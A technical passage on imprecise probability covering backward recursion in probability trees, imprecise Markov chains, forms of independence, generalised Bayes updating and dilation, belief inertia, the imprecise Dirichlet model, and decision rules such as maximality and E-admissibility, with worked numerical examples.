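This is the law of iterated lower expectations. When each local model contains a single distribution, it becomes the rule that an expectation is the average of the expectations the agent will have after the next event. De Cooman and Hermans trace the backward method to Christiaan Huygens, who used it in the seventeenth century to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. They also note that the recursion needs gambles even when the agent wants only a probability. After one step back from the end, the bet on the machine is no longer a bet on an event, since it is worth 0.8 or 0.3 rather than 1 or 0.

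### Why the recursion gives the most cautious belief

The price of 0.70 for the two-day bet follows from deals that the agent already accepts. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal 1 if the machine works tomorrow and the day after, and 0 if not. Today the agent buys half a unit of the bet on tomorrow, at a rate of 0.8. Tomorrow it buys one unit of the bet on the following day, for 0.8 if the machine is working and 0.3 if it isn't. That second price equals $0.3+\tfrac12X_1$, so the total gain is

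$$\tfrac12\,(X_1-0.8)+\big(X_2-0.3-\tfrac12X_1\big)=X_2-0.7$$

Together, the two deals are equivalent to buying the two-day bet for 0.70. No combination of one-step deals can justify a higher price, because a machine whose chances are always 0.8 and 0.3 fits every local model and has probability 0.70 of working in two days.

Natural extension therefore gives the same answer as the recursion, and de Cooman and Hermans prove this for every tree of limited depth. T'Joens and colleagues reach the same conclusion without assuming that lower expectations are betting prices. In terms of lower expectations, they require four things of a belief about whole trajectories:

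- It agrees with the local models about every next event.
- After a given history, only payoffs on trajectories that continue that history matter.
- A gamble that never pays less than another never has a lower expectation.
- The lower expectation of a gamble today is at least today's lower expectation of the value it will have after the next event.

The fourth condition is easy to justify for an agent that thinks in terms of prices, because the agent can buy a gamble that pays 0.8 or 0.3 tomorrow and then use the payoff to buy the bet.

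Any belief that meets all four conditions must match the local models at the last step, so it agrees with the recursion there. At each step back from there, the fourth condition allows its lower expectation to be higher than the recursion's, but never lower. The recursion satisfies that condition with equality, so it makes the fewest commitments of any belief that meets all four.

Processes with no last step need a further condition. Suppose a machine is certain to work each day, whatever has happened before. Then the chance that it breaks within $n$ days is 0 for every $n$. Coherence alone still allows an upper probability of 1 that it breaks eventually, because a hedge that covers only finitely many days can't rule out a later failure. T'Joens and colleagues discuss such a process and add a condition that links the expectation of a limit to the expectations of the finite gambles that approach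 it. With that condition, the upper probability of an eventual failure is 0.

A betting game due to Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, which T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) describe in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*, gives the same global belief. The players are Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. In each round, Forecaster offers gambles on the next event, Skeptic picks one, and Reality decides the outcome. The upper expectation of a payoff is the smallest starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure of finishing with at least that payoff. For the two-day bet on the machine, that starting capital is 0.86.

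### What the calculation costs

Over three days, the machine's tree has seven points at which the next state is undetermined: one today, two tomorrow and four the day after. If we tried every combination of the highest and lowest chance at those points, we would have to compare 128 joint distributions. Over ten days, there would be $2^{1023}$ combinations.

The recursion avoids this comparison by solving a separate minimisation at each point. On a general tree it must still visit every history, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. The machine requires much less computation because it is an imprecise Markov chain, in which the local model depends only on the current state. All histories that end with a working machine on a given day therefore share one calculation. Three hundred days need at most 600 small minimisations, against about $2\times10^{90}$ trajectories.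 De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur report in *Propagating imprecise probabilities through event trees* that the complexity of such a forecast is linear in the number of steps, with each step quadratic in the number of states. They note that precise chains have the same complexity, so imprecision adds little computation here.

This saving also depends on the payoff. It remains when the payoff is a total that builds up day by day, because the agent only has to add each day's payoff as it works backwards. For example, the expected number of days the machine works out of three is between 2.15 and 2.604. If the payoff depends on how today's state compares with an earlier one, the recursion must also keep track of the earlier state. If the payoff depends irregularly on the entire history, no histories can be merged and the computation becomes exponential again.

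Miranda and Van Camp, in *The Law of Iterated Expectation and Imprecise Probabilities*, find that the recursion often produces a belief about whole trajectories that cannot be stored in a compact form. One popular compact form, the linear-vacuous mixture, takes a precise distribution and moves some of the weight to the worst case. Suppose an agent describes each of two coin tosses by a fair distribution with 10% of the weight on the worst case, so that each result has a lower probability of 0.45 whatever happened before. Each of the four possible pairs of results then has a lower probability of 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2025. In a linear-vacuous mixture, the lower probability of "heads first" would be the sum of the lower probabilities of its two pairs, 0.405, but here it is 0.45. Miranda and Van Camp prove that combining two linear-vacuous mixtures in this way never yields another.

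A different problem arises with belief functions, a restricted class of lower probabilities with its own methods of combination. In one example, outcome $a$ has a lower probability of 0.2 and outcome $b$ has 0.6. Outcome $c$ has a lower probability of 0.3 after $a$ and 0.1 after $b$. The recursion gives $c$ a lower probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, but a published rule for belief functions gives 0.126. An agent that used this rule would offer less for a bet on $c$ than its own one-step prices commit it to. The recursion does carry over unchanged to sets of desirable gambles, and to the more general models that describe which options an agent would reject from a menu. An agent is therefore usually better off storing its one-step beliefs and running the recursion whenever it needs an answer.

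### Long runs

Forecasts for the machine depend less on its present state the further ahead they look. The lower chance of working approaches 0.6 and the upper chance approaches 5/6, about 0.833. After ten days both are within 0.001 of these limits, whether the machine started out working or broken. De Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis (2014), in *A Study of Imprecise Markov Chains*, prove a corresponding result for time averages. The fraction of days on which the machine works ends up between the same two limits, except on a set of trajectories with upper probability zero, but it need not settle on a single value.

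One-step beliefs can also commit an agent to near-certainty about long runs. Suppose the agent buys a one-unit bet on the machine every day, for 0.8 when it is working and 0.3 when it is broken. A law of large numbers in de Cooman and Hermans says that over $N$ such bets, the lower probability that the average loss stays within $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1-e^{-N\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For 2,000 days and an average loss of at most 0.1, this is 0.993. If the agent loses more than that, it has seen an event to which it gave a probability below 1%, which is good evidence that its intervals were wrong. This test uses only the local models for histories that occurred, so an agent can test its one-step beliefs without writing down the rest of the tree.

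### What one-step beliefs can't express

A coin has an unknown chance of heads, $p$, which is between 0.2 and 0.8 and is the same on every toss. Two tosses give different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, which ranges from 0.32, when $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8, to 0.5, when $p$ is 0.5.

To put this belief into a tree, we need its one-step parts. The first toss lands heads with a chance between 0.2 and 0.8. The same interval applies to the second toss after either result, because each candidate value of $p$ gives the same chance whatever came first. But a tree built from these intervals also allows the second toss to have a 0.8 chance of heads after heads and 0.2 after tails, in which case the tosses differ with probability only 0.2. Swapping those two chances makes them differ with probability 0.8. The tree therefore gives an interval of 0.2 to 0.8 for the probability that the tosses differ, although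 no fixed bias between 0.2 and 0.8 produces either end.

A set of distributions over trajectories is rectangular if it contains every joint distribution built by taking one member's belief about the first event and then, after each history, any member's belief about the next event. The member can differ from one history to another. An imprecise probability tree always describes a rectangular set because, as de Cooman and colleagues explain, its bounds range over every way of choosing one distribution from each local model. The set for the fixed-bias coin isn't rectangular, because the beliefs after different histories must all use the same bias.

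A single joint distribution is always rectangular, because there is only one belief to choose at each point. A Bayesian who thinks the coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 can therefore use a tree without losing information. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails, and the tosses differ with probability 0.32. A tree loses information only when the agent allows several one-step beliefs at some points and also knows something about how the beliefs at different points are linked.

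Combining one-step lower probabilities can give a smaller value than the original lower probability even with a single draw, if the agent learns the result in stages. In an example from de Cooman and Hermans, an urn contains red, green and blue balls, and the agent gives each colour a lower probability of 1/4. A colour-blind observer first reports only whether the ball is blue. The lower probability that it isn't blue is 1/2, and the lower probability of green given that it isn't blue is 1/3. Multiplying these gives green a lower probability of 1/6, less than the original 1/4. The two worst cases can't occur together, because "not blue" has probability 1/2 only if red and green have 1/4 each, and then the probability of green given "not blue" is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

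Splitting the museum director's belief into one-step beliefs can lose all of its information. In the earlier case, the director is confident only that the expected number of successful steps is 2. This belief is compatible with either certain success or certain failure at the first step. The same is true of the second and third steps after every possible history. For example, if the three steps always succeed or fail together, the third is certain to fail once the first two have failed. Every one-step interval for the probability of success therefore runs from 0 to 1, and a tree built from those intervals allows any expected total from 0 to 3.

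An agent whose evidence is about totals should keep its prices for those totals and apply natural extension to those prices directly, even though this takes more computation. Trees suit an agent whose evidence is about what happens next. They are also convenient for planning, because rectangular sets let an agent choose actions by the same backward method, as in robust Markov decision processes. Infra-Bayesian models can also let the set of distributions depend on the agent's policy.

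### Kinds of independence

Even a tree with wide intervals contains a substantial claim about how events are related. Suppose each of ten steps in a plan succeeds with a chance between 0.85 and 0.95, whatever happened in the earlier steps. The chance that all ten succeed is then between 0.20 and 0.60. If the director had the same interval for each step taken by itself, but no assurance that it holds whatever happened earlier, the chance that all ten succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

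With precise probabilities there is one notion of independence, but with credal sets there are several. Two tosses of a coin, each with a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.8, show how far apart they can be:

| What the agent assumes about the two tosses | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how they are related | 0 to 1 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Strong independence | 0.32 to 0.68 |
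| The same unknown chance of heads on both, with independent tosses | 0.32 to 0.5 |

Epistemic irrelevance, the assumption in the tree, means that learning the first result wouldn't change the agent's interval for the second. Strong independence means that the tosses are independent under each of the distributions from which the agent builds its credal set, though the chance of heads may differ between tosses. For example, the chance of heads could be 0.2 on the first toss and 0.8 on the second, and the results would then differ with probability 0.68. If the agent knew that the chance of heads was exactly 0.5 on each toss, the last three assumptions would all give 0.5, and the first would still give 0 to 1.

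Irrelevance thus concerns the agent's own opinions, while strong independence concerns every candidate description of the world. An agent that has no reason to revise its interval has grounds to assume irrelevance but not strong independence. Irrelevance can also hold in one direction only. In the tree for the coin, the first toss is irrelevant to the second, but the second may be highly relevant to the first. If the chance of heads is 0.8 on the first toss, and on the second toss is 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, someone who sees only that the second toss landed heads should give the first toss a 0.94 chance of heads.

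The same choice arises for Markov chains. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, distinguishes three readings of a chain with interval chances. For the machine, they give the same answer to any question about a single day, because the chances 0.8 and 0.3 always produce the lower bound and 0.9 and 0.5 always produce the upper one. They come apart for a bet that compares two days. Starting from a working machine, consider a bet that its state in three days will be the same as its state tomorrow:

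| Reading | What the machine's daily chances may do | Chance of the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Stay fixed at unknown values | 0.662 to 0.808 |
| Strong independence | Change from day to day, but depend only on the current state | 0.650 to 0.812 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | Depend on the whole history | 0.620 to 0.829 |

The last row shows that an imprecise Markov chain can include processes that aren't Markov chains. De Cooman and colleagues call such a chain "superficially Markov". Its intervals depend only on the current state, but the actual chances within them may depend on anything in the past.

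Credal networks apply these ideas to arbitrary diagrams by replacing each conditional distribution in a Bayesian network with a credal set. The machine over three days is a simple example, with an arrow from each day's state to the next and none from the first day to the third. For a 300-step plan with the same structure, the director needs 599 intervals in place of 599 exact numbers. But the diagram and the intervals don't determine the answer by themselves. For the bet on the machine, the lower probability is 0.65 if the missing arrow means strong independence and 0.62 if it means irrelevance. The recursion computes 0.62 directly, because irrelevance lets it find the worst case separately after each history. Strong independence requires the same chances after all histories that end in the same state, so it may rule out combining those worst cases.

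Even under irrelevance, the recursion assumes that any probability in one state's interval can be combined with any probability in another's. Škulj calls this having separately specified rows. Suppose a factory has one of two types of machine and doesn't know which. The first type rarely breaks but is hard to repair: it works the next day with probability 0.9 if it works today and 0.3 if it is broken. The second breaks more often but is easier to repair, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the machine works today, it will work in two days with probability 0.84 if it is the first type and 0.74 if it is the second. The recursion uses only the separate intervals and gives 0.70 to 0.86, because it also allows a machine that breaks often and is hard to repair, and one that rarely breaks and is easy to repair.

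### Reasoning about the past

Someone who finds the machine working today might ask whether it was working yesterday. With a precise chain, Bayes' rule turns forward chances into backward ones. Once a two-state chain has settled down, the backward chances equal the forward ones, so the chain is reversible, meaning that a recording of it would look statistically the same played in reverse.

Škulj shows that this fails for imprecise chains, even with two states. In the machine example, the long-run chance that the machine was working yesterday is between 0.6 and 0.833. Under strong independence, we can combine any value in that range with any of the daily chances. If the machine works today, the chance that it also worked yesterday is then between 0.706 and 0.9375, which is wider than the forward interval of 0.8 to 0.9. If it is broken today, the chance that it worked yesterday is between 0.176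 and 0.667, compared with a forward interval of 0.3 to 0.5.

If we treat these backward intervals as the local models of a new chain, the interval for the long-run chance that the machine works widens to between 0.375 and 0.914. Reversing the order of time can't change how often the machine works. The extra width comes from combining backward chances that belong to different long-run frequencies. The backward process is well defined as a set of joint distributions, but that set isn't rectangular when read from the end to the beginning.

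Škulj addresses this by replacing the one-step beliefs with a credal set of joint distributions for two consecutive states. Reversing time then only swaps the two states, and a stationary chain is reversible exactly when the swap leaves the set unchanged. The set can express links that separate one-step beliefs can't, but using it means giving up the fast recursion for now. Computing an expectation that involves two consecutive days takes one small linear program. For longer payoffs the program grows rapidly with the number of days, and Škulj leaves faster methods to future work.

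## Learning from evidence with a set of distributions

The one-step beliefs in a tree describe what an agent now thinks would follow each history. Once a history occurs, the agent needs a rule for updating its prices. Walley's theory derives this rule from conditional bets, which lapse unless an event $B$ occurs.

Let $B$ also stand for the gamble that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that agrees to buy $f$ for $m$ if $B$ occurs, and otherwise to do nothing, gets the payoff $B(f-m)$. The conditional lower prevision $\underline{P}(f\mid B)$ is the highest price below which the agent will commit to such a deal today. Walley's updating principle requires the agent to use the same price after learning that $B$ has occurred and nothing else. If $B$ has a positive lower probability, only one price is coherent, namely the $m$ for which

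$$\underline{P}\big(B(f-m)\big)=0$$

This equation is the generalised Bayes rule. Under any distribution $p$, the deal's expectation is $p(B)\,[E_p(f\mid B)-m]$. If $p(B)$ is positive for every $p$ in the credal set, the lowest of these expectations is zero exactly when $m$ is the lowest conditional expectation. The agent can therefore find $m$ by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set and taking the lowest resulting expectation of $f$.

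Miranda gives the example of a race between three horses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The agent's lower probabilities that each horse wins are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3. Its lower probabilities for pairs are 0.4 that $a$ or $b$ wins, 0.6 for $a$ or $c$, and 0.7 for $b$ or $c$. If an injury rules out $c$, the worst case for $a$ comes from the distribution that gave the horses 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the new lower probability of $a$ is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Dividing the old lower probability of $a$ by that of "$a$ or $b$" would give 0.25, which is too high because it ignores how probable $b$ might be.

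### Evidence with a lower probability of zero

The rule doesn't determine a single price when some distribution in the set gives the evidence probability zero. Jack's credal set in the game show includes a distribution under which the ball is certainly red. Suppose he learns that it isn't red. Any deal that is called off if the ball is red has an expectation of zero under that distribution, so for the prize $f_1$ the equation holds at every price up to 5,000 euros. Coherence alone then commits Jack only to the worst payoff still possible, which is zero euros. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) calls such an answer completely uninformative about the agent's beliefs.

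The usual repair is the regular extension, which *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) defines as

$$\underline{R}(f\mid B)=\inf\left\{\frac{E_p(Bf)}{p(B)} : p\in\mathcal{M}(\underline{P}),\ p(B)>0\right\}$$

It drops the distributions that gave the evidence probability zero and conditions the rest on the evidence. Jack's original prices implied that green is at least as probable as black. This is still true in every remaining distribution, so he will now pay up to 5,000 euros for $f_1$.

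That is surely closer to what Jack thinks, but his prices don't quite imply it. The relevant deals have a lower expectation of exactly zero, which is the only case where prices don't determine whether a deal is desirable. Specifying a set of desirable gambles settles it.

### White's coin

Conditioning every distribution in the set can make a belief less precise no matter what the agent learns. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Roger White, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through it. You know nothing about a proposition $X$. Someone who knows whether $X$ is true writes the true one of "$X$" and "not $X$" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then hides which side is which. The coin lands with "$X$" showing. How likely is it that it landed heads?

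Let $x$ be the probability of $X$. The coin shows "$X$" if it lands heads and $X$ is true, or if it lands tails and $X$ is false. The probability of this is $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-x)$, which is 1/2 for every $x$. The probability of heads given that "$X$" shows is therefore $\tfrac12x$ divided by $\tfrac12$, which is $x$.

| Probability of $X$ | Heads, before looking | Heads, if "$X$" shows | Heads, if "not $X$" shows |
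|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that knows nothing about $X$ has a credal set that includes every row. Its probability of heads is exactly 1/2 before it looks, but widens to anywhere from 0 to 1 afterwards, whichever side shows, an effect called dilation.

It happens because the meaning of the evidence depends on something the agent left open. Someone certain of $X$ and someone certain that $X$ is false could each read the result off the coin, but in opposite ways. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, find "an unspecified but necessary piece of relational knowledge" behind several famous puzzles. In one, a guard knows which of three prisoners, chosen at random, will get parole. Prisoner A asks him to name one of the other two who will be executed, and he names B.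 If A is getting parole, the guard could have named either, and A doesn't know how he would choose. If he would have named B with probability $q$, A's chance is now $q/(1+q)$. Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, A's chance goes from 1/3 to an interval from 0 to 1/2, and the same would have happened if the guard had named C.

A missing medical result can have the same effect. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a patient who has a 99% chance of being healthy and takes a perfectly accurate test, but the result is missing. The patient is certainly healthy if only negative results go missing, and certainly ill if only positive ones do. A doctor who has no idea why results go missing is left with an interval from 0 to 1 for the probability that the patient is healthy, and can narrow it only by finding out why.

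The museum's second exhibition involves dilation too. The director priced a bet on each step at 0.9 and left open how the steps are related, so the chance that both the grant and the loan succeed could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9. Here is the chance of the loan once the director hears about the grant:

| Chance that both succeed | Loan, if the grant succeeds | Loan, if the grant fails |
|---|---|---|
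| 0.80 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.944 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

The exact 0.9 becomes an interval from 0.889 to 1 if the grant succeeds, and from 0 to 1 if it fails. If the director had also assigned a probability of 0.85 to both steps succeeding, these intervals would be single values, 0.944 and 0.5. The dilation occurs because the director left the correlation between the steps unspecified. That correlation doesn't affect the expected number of successes, but it matters when the director uses one step's result to judge another.

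The example also shows that the width of an interval doesn't reliably indicate how much evidence it rests on. The director knows strictly more after hearing about the grant.

### When dilation happens

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler restate their results in *Demystifying Dilation*. An experiment dilates an event $E$ if, for every possible result $H$, the interval for $E$ given $H$ extends beyond the original interval at both ends. Any distribution that gives the lowest value of $p(E\mid H)$ must make $E$ and $H$ negatively correlated, because its $p(E\mid H)$ is below the lower probability of $E$ and hence below its own $p(E)$. By the same reasoning, any distribution that gives the highest value must make them positively correlated. A closed convex set must also contain a distribution under which $E$ and $H$ are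 independent.

These conditions are necessary for dilation but not sufficient. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found a sufficient condition. For every result $H$, some distribution that gives $E$ its lowest probability must make $E$ and $H$ negatively correlated, and some distribution that gives $E$ its highest probability must make them positively correlated. Pedersen and Wheeler give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for closed convex sets. For each $H$, all distributions that put $p(E\mid H)$ close enough to its lowest value must make $E$ and $H$ negatively correlated, and all those that put it close enough to its highest value must make them positively correlated.

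If $E$ starts with an exact probability and the experiment has two possible results, dilation occurs exactly when the agent's set contains both a distribution with a positive correlation and one with a negative correlation. Suppose the director judged the chance that both steps succeed to be between 0.83 and 0.87. Independence would make it 0.81, so every distribution now has a positive correlation. The chance of the loan becomes 0.922 to 0.967 if the grant succeeds and 0.3 to 0.7 if it fails, so learning the result moves the chance up or down even though it leaves a range. The director needs to know only the direction of the correlation to avoid dilation here.

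### Is dilation irrational?

White thinks his example refutes imprecise probability. Seeing "$X$" on the coin seems to give no evidence about heads to someone who knows nothing about $X$. White also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which requires a rational agent to adopt now any opinion it knows it will hold after learning more. You know that your interval for heads will run from 0 to 1 whichever side shows, so by this principle it should already run from 0 to 1, which would mean ignoring the fact that the coin is fair.

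James Joyce rejects the claim that the evidence is irrelevant. The side that shows is uninformative about heads only if $X$ has a probability of exactly 1/2, and the agent has no evidence for that number. Joyce says the agent will hold one of two different beliefs with the same interval. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* quotes his central claim that there is "no single belief state for $H$ that you will inhabit whatever you learn".

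The difference appears in the agent's other prices. If "$X$" shows, heads came up exactly if $X$ is true, so the agent would swap a bet on heads for a bet on $X$. If "not $X$" shows, it would swap a bet on heads for a bet against $X$. Each distribution in the set also satisfies reflection, because its two possible later probabilities for heads, $x$ and $1-x$, are equally likely and average 1/2.

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it helps less with an agent that only wants to bet on heads. Both states are equally unhelpful to that agent, and the agent may even pay to avoid looking at the coin.

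Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right, because one event can be epistemically irrelevant to another without being independent of it under every distribution. They therefore distinguish proper dilation, where the set correctly represents what the agent knows about how the events are related, from improper dilation, where the set omits some of that knowledge. They argue that an agent that knows the announcement is irrelevant to the first coin should build this knowledge into its set and let it override dilation.

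Their distinction is useful for badly built models, but it doesn't support White's intuition if the agent keeps using the generalised Bayes rule. Under that rule, the interval for heads stays at 1/2 after either sighting only if every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases. A distribution can do this only if it also gives $X$ a probability of 1/2, so the agent would no longer be ignorant about $X$.

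Eva and Stern show that the problem doesn't depend on sets of distributions, or even on numbers. In their example, one coin is fair and another, with a black side and a grey side, has an unknown bias. You compare events only by how confident you are in them. You are equally confident in heads and tails, but you make no comparison between black and grey. After both tosses, you learn either that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black, or that it landed heads if and only if the second landed grey.

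You could stay equally confident in heads and tails after learning "heads exactly if black" only if you had already been as confident in "heads and black" as in "tails and grey". Adding "heads and grey" to both sides makes you as confident in heads as in grey. Adding "tails and black" instead makes you as confident in black as in tails. Since you are equally confident in heads and tails, you must be as confident in black as in grey, but you had made no comparison between them. Eva and Stern also show that rejecting the step of adding the same event to both sides leads to a worse puzzle, in which learning the second coin's colour alone changes your opinion about the first.

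They conclude that we must give up one of three principles: matching your confidence to known chances, suspending judgement when you have no evidence, or deferring to your better-informed future self (reflection). They don't say which, but they suggest that failing to defer to a future self who has no opinion is less serious than failing to defer to one who has, though they worry that this future self is undecided because it knows more. For an agent with a credal set, weakening reflection seems to be the smallest concession, because every distribution in the set still obeys the original principle. As Eva and Stern point out, an agent that has only comparisons can't use that defence.

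Other updating rules also give odd results. Dempster's rule, which Gong and Meng compare with the generalised Bayes rule, finds the upper probability of $A$ given $B$ by dividing the upper probability of $A$ and $B$ together by the upper probability of $B$. Suppose a boxer fights a wrestler, someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports only that the boxer won exactly if the coin landed heads. If nothing is known about how the fight and the toss are related, Dempster's rule gives the boxer and the wrestler upper probabilities of 0.5/1 each, so each has a probability of exactly 1/2. The opposite report would have given the same result, so an agent with no opinion about the fight ends up with an exact probability whichever report it hears, which seems at least as strange as dilation.

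Caprio, Chen and colleagues remark in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise model. Infra-Bayesianism uses another update, which also tracks payoffs in outcomes that didn't occur.

### Belief inertia

An agent that starts with no opinion at all may never form one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent's probability for the first hypothesis is anywhere from 0 to 1. It sees eight heads in ten tosses, which is $4^6$, or 4,096, times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A distribution that gave the first hypothesis a probability of $x$ now gives it

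$$\frac{4096\,x}{4096\,x+(1-x)}$$

This takes every value from 0 to 1 as $x$ does. For example, a distribution that initially assigned a probability of 1/4,097 now assigns 1/2. The interval still runs from 0 to 1, and no amount of such evidence will change it. If the agent had instead started with an interval from 0.01 to 0.99, its new lower probability would be about 0.976.

Walley gave a reason to start with the interval from 0 to 1. According to *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), he proved that this vacuous belief is the only coherent one that treats all outcomes alike and doesn't depend on how finely one divides them. The consequence didn't trouble Walley, who considered complete ignorance a "rather trivial state of uncertainty" and didn't expect a model of it to be much use in practice.

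The problem is harder for philosophers who think a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Such a set includes distributions that make the future likely to differ from the past. Bradley's *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* describes one that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each of two tosses, but makes a second head almost impossible after a first. Bradley comments that people who accommodate inductive sceptics by including such distributions can't expect to learn.

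Susanna Rinard concludes that the vacuous belief is never legitimate, while Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a much more general problem. Xu (2025) adds in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether the agent thought of a possibility before or after collecting the evidence.

### Learning from counts

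A prior can say almost nothing about the next outcome and still learn quickly. The standard example is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. For a request that either succeeds or fails, each distribution in the set behaves as if it had already seen $s$ imaginary requests, of which a fraction $t$ succeeded. After $n$ successes in $N$ real requests, its probability for the next success is

$$\frac{n+st}{N+s}$$

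All the distributions share the same $s$, but $t$ can be anything between 0 and 1. Letting $t$ approach 0 and 1 gives the lower and upper probabilities, $n/(N+s)$ and $(n+s)/(N+s)$. Suppose the museum looks up its past requests to borrow paintings:

| Past requests | Successes | Chance of the next success, $s=1$ | Chance of the next success, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
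| 10 | 7 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.686 to 0.706 |

With no records, the interval runs from 0 to 1, as it did for the agent that couldn't learn. But its width is $s/(N+s)$, which shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) proves a similar result for quantities that can take infinitely many values. The first success has lower probability zero, so the agent needs the regular extension to update on it.

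The set is vacuous about the next request, but it restricts how requests are related. Under every distribution in it, requests are repeated trials with the same unknown chance of success, so each success makes the next more likely. The shared $s$ also limits how slowly any distribution can change as records accumulate. Bradley considers a set that allows every value of $s$. Each distribution in that set changes with the evidence, but the interval stays at 0 to 1, because however many records there are, some distribution has an $s$ so large that they barely affect it.

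*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that setting $s=2$ makes the model learn too fast about events that have never occurred. For example, after twenty trials without a failure, the upper probability of a failure has fallen to 0.09. The paper proposes letting $s$ vary within limits, which widens the interval when the data conflict with prior expectations.

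The model also assumes that the records are accurate. If any entry might be wrong in either direction, all seven recorded successes could be clerical errors, so a distribution that started with nearly all its probability on requests never succeeding can keep it there. The set contains distributions arbitrarily close to certainty, so the interval returns to 0 to 1.

Another way to escape inertia is to discard distributions that predicted the evidence badly, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo. Suppose the agent with the two hypotheses about a coin drops every distribution that gave the ten tosses less than a tenth of the probability that the best one did. The remaining distributions all gave the first hypothesis a prior probability of at least 0.0998, so its lower probability after updating is 0.998. This rule lets the agent learn, but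 the one-tenth threshold is arbitrary and the agent no longer honours the conditional prices it had before the tosses.

The same rule has no effect on White's coin example, because every distribution gave "$X$" a probability of exactly 1/2. It doesn't help the museum's director either, because the director's distributions all gave the grant a 0.9 chance. Those distributions differ only in what the grant implies about the loan, so the director would need records of grants and loans together to tell them apart.

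## Choosing between options when expectations are intervals

An agent may have to act while its expectations are still intervals, even after it has learned all it can. With a single distribution it would choose the option with the highest expectation, but which option that is can depend on which distribution in the credal set it uses. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five rules for choosing. All five amount to maximising expected utility when the set contains only one distribution, but they can give five different answers otherwise.

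### Five rules and one forecast

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.6, and an agent must choose one of four options. The choice has no effect on the weather.

| Option | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry | Lowest expectation | Highest expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 9.8 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

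Maximin chooses the option whose lowest expectation is highest, which is C. Maximax chooses the option whose highest expectation is highest, which is A.

The other three rules may permit several options and leave the agent to pick among them. Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest expectation is below another option's lowest. C has the highest lower bound, 3.5, and all four options survive because each one's highest expectation is at least 3.5. The rule would reject an offer of 3.4 for certain.

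Maximality rejects an option if a single rival has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set. It rejects D because A yields 0.2 more whatever the weather. It keeps C, which is better than A when the chance of rain is below 0.35 and better than B when the chance is above 0.5. It also keeps A and B, since each has the highest expectation somewhere in the range.

E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. B is best when the chance of rain is below 7/17, or about 0.41, and A is best when it is higher. At 7/17, A and B both have an expectation of 4.12, so C is never best, and E-admissibility permits only A and B.

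| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximin | C |
| Maximax | A |
| E-admissibility | A, B |
| Maximality | A, B, C |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C, D |

Interval dominance keeps D because it compares A's lowest expectation with D's highest, as if the chance of rain could be 0.3 for A and 0.6 for D. It rejects $g$ in favour of $f$ when $\underline{P}(f)>\overline{P}(g)$, while maximality does so when $\underline{P}(f-g)>0$. Troffaes first removes any option that does no better than a rival in any outcome and worse in at least one, which would remove D. But this step would not remove a version of D that paid 9.7 in the rain and 0.1 on a dry day, because that version beats A when it stays dry. A's expectation is still higher by at least 0.02 under every distribution in the set.

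Taking the difference between two options can also let an agent with no joint distribution choose between them, even when it can't put an exact price on either. In the museum's second exhibition, each of three steps has a fair price of 0.9, and a one-unit bet that all three succeed is worth anything from 0.7 to 0.9. A package of that bet and a one-unit bet on the first step, bought for 0.8, is worth anything from 0.8 to 1. The two intervals overlap, so interval dominance can't choose between the bet and the package. But the package is worth exactly 0.1 more under every joint distribution that fits the director's prices, because the unknown correlations affect both options equally.

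### How the rules fit together

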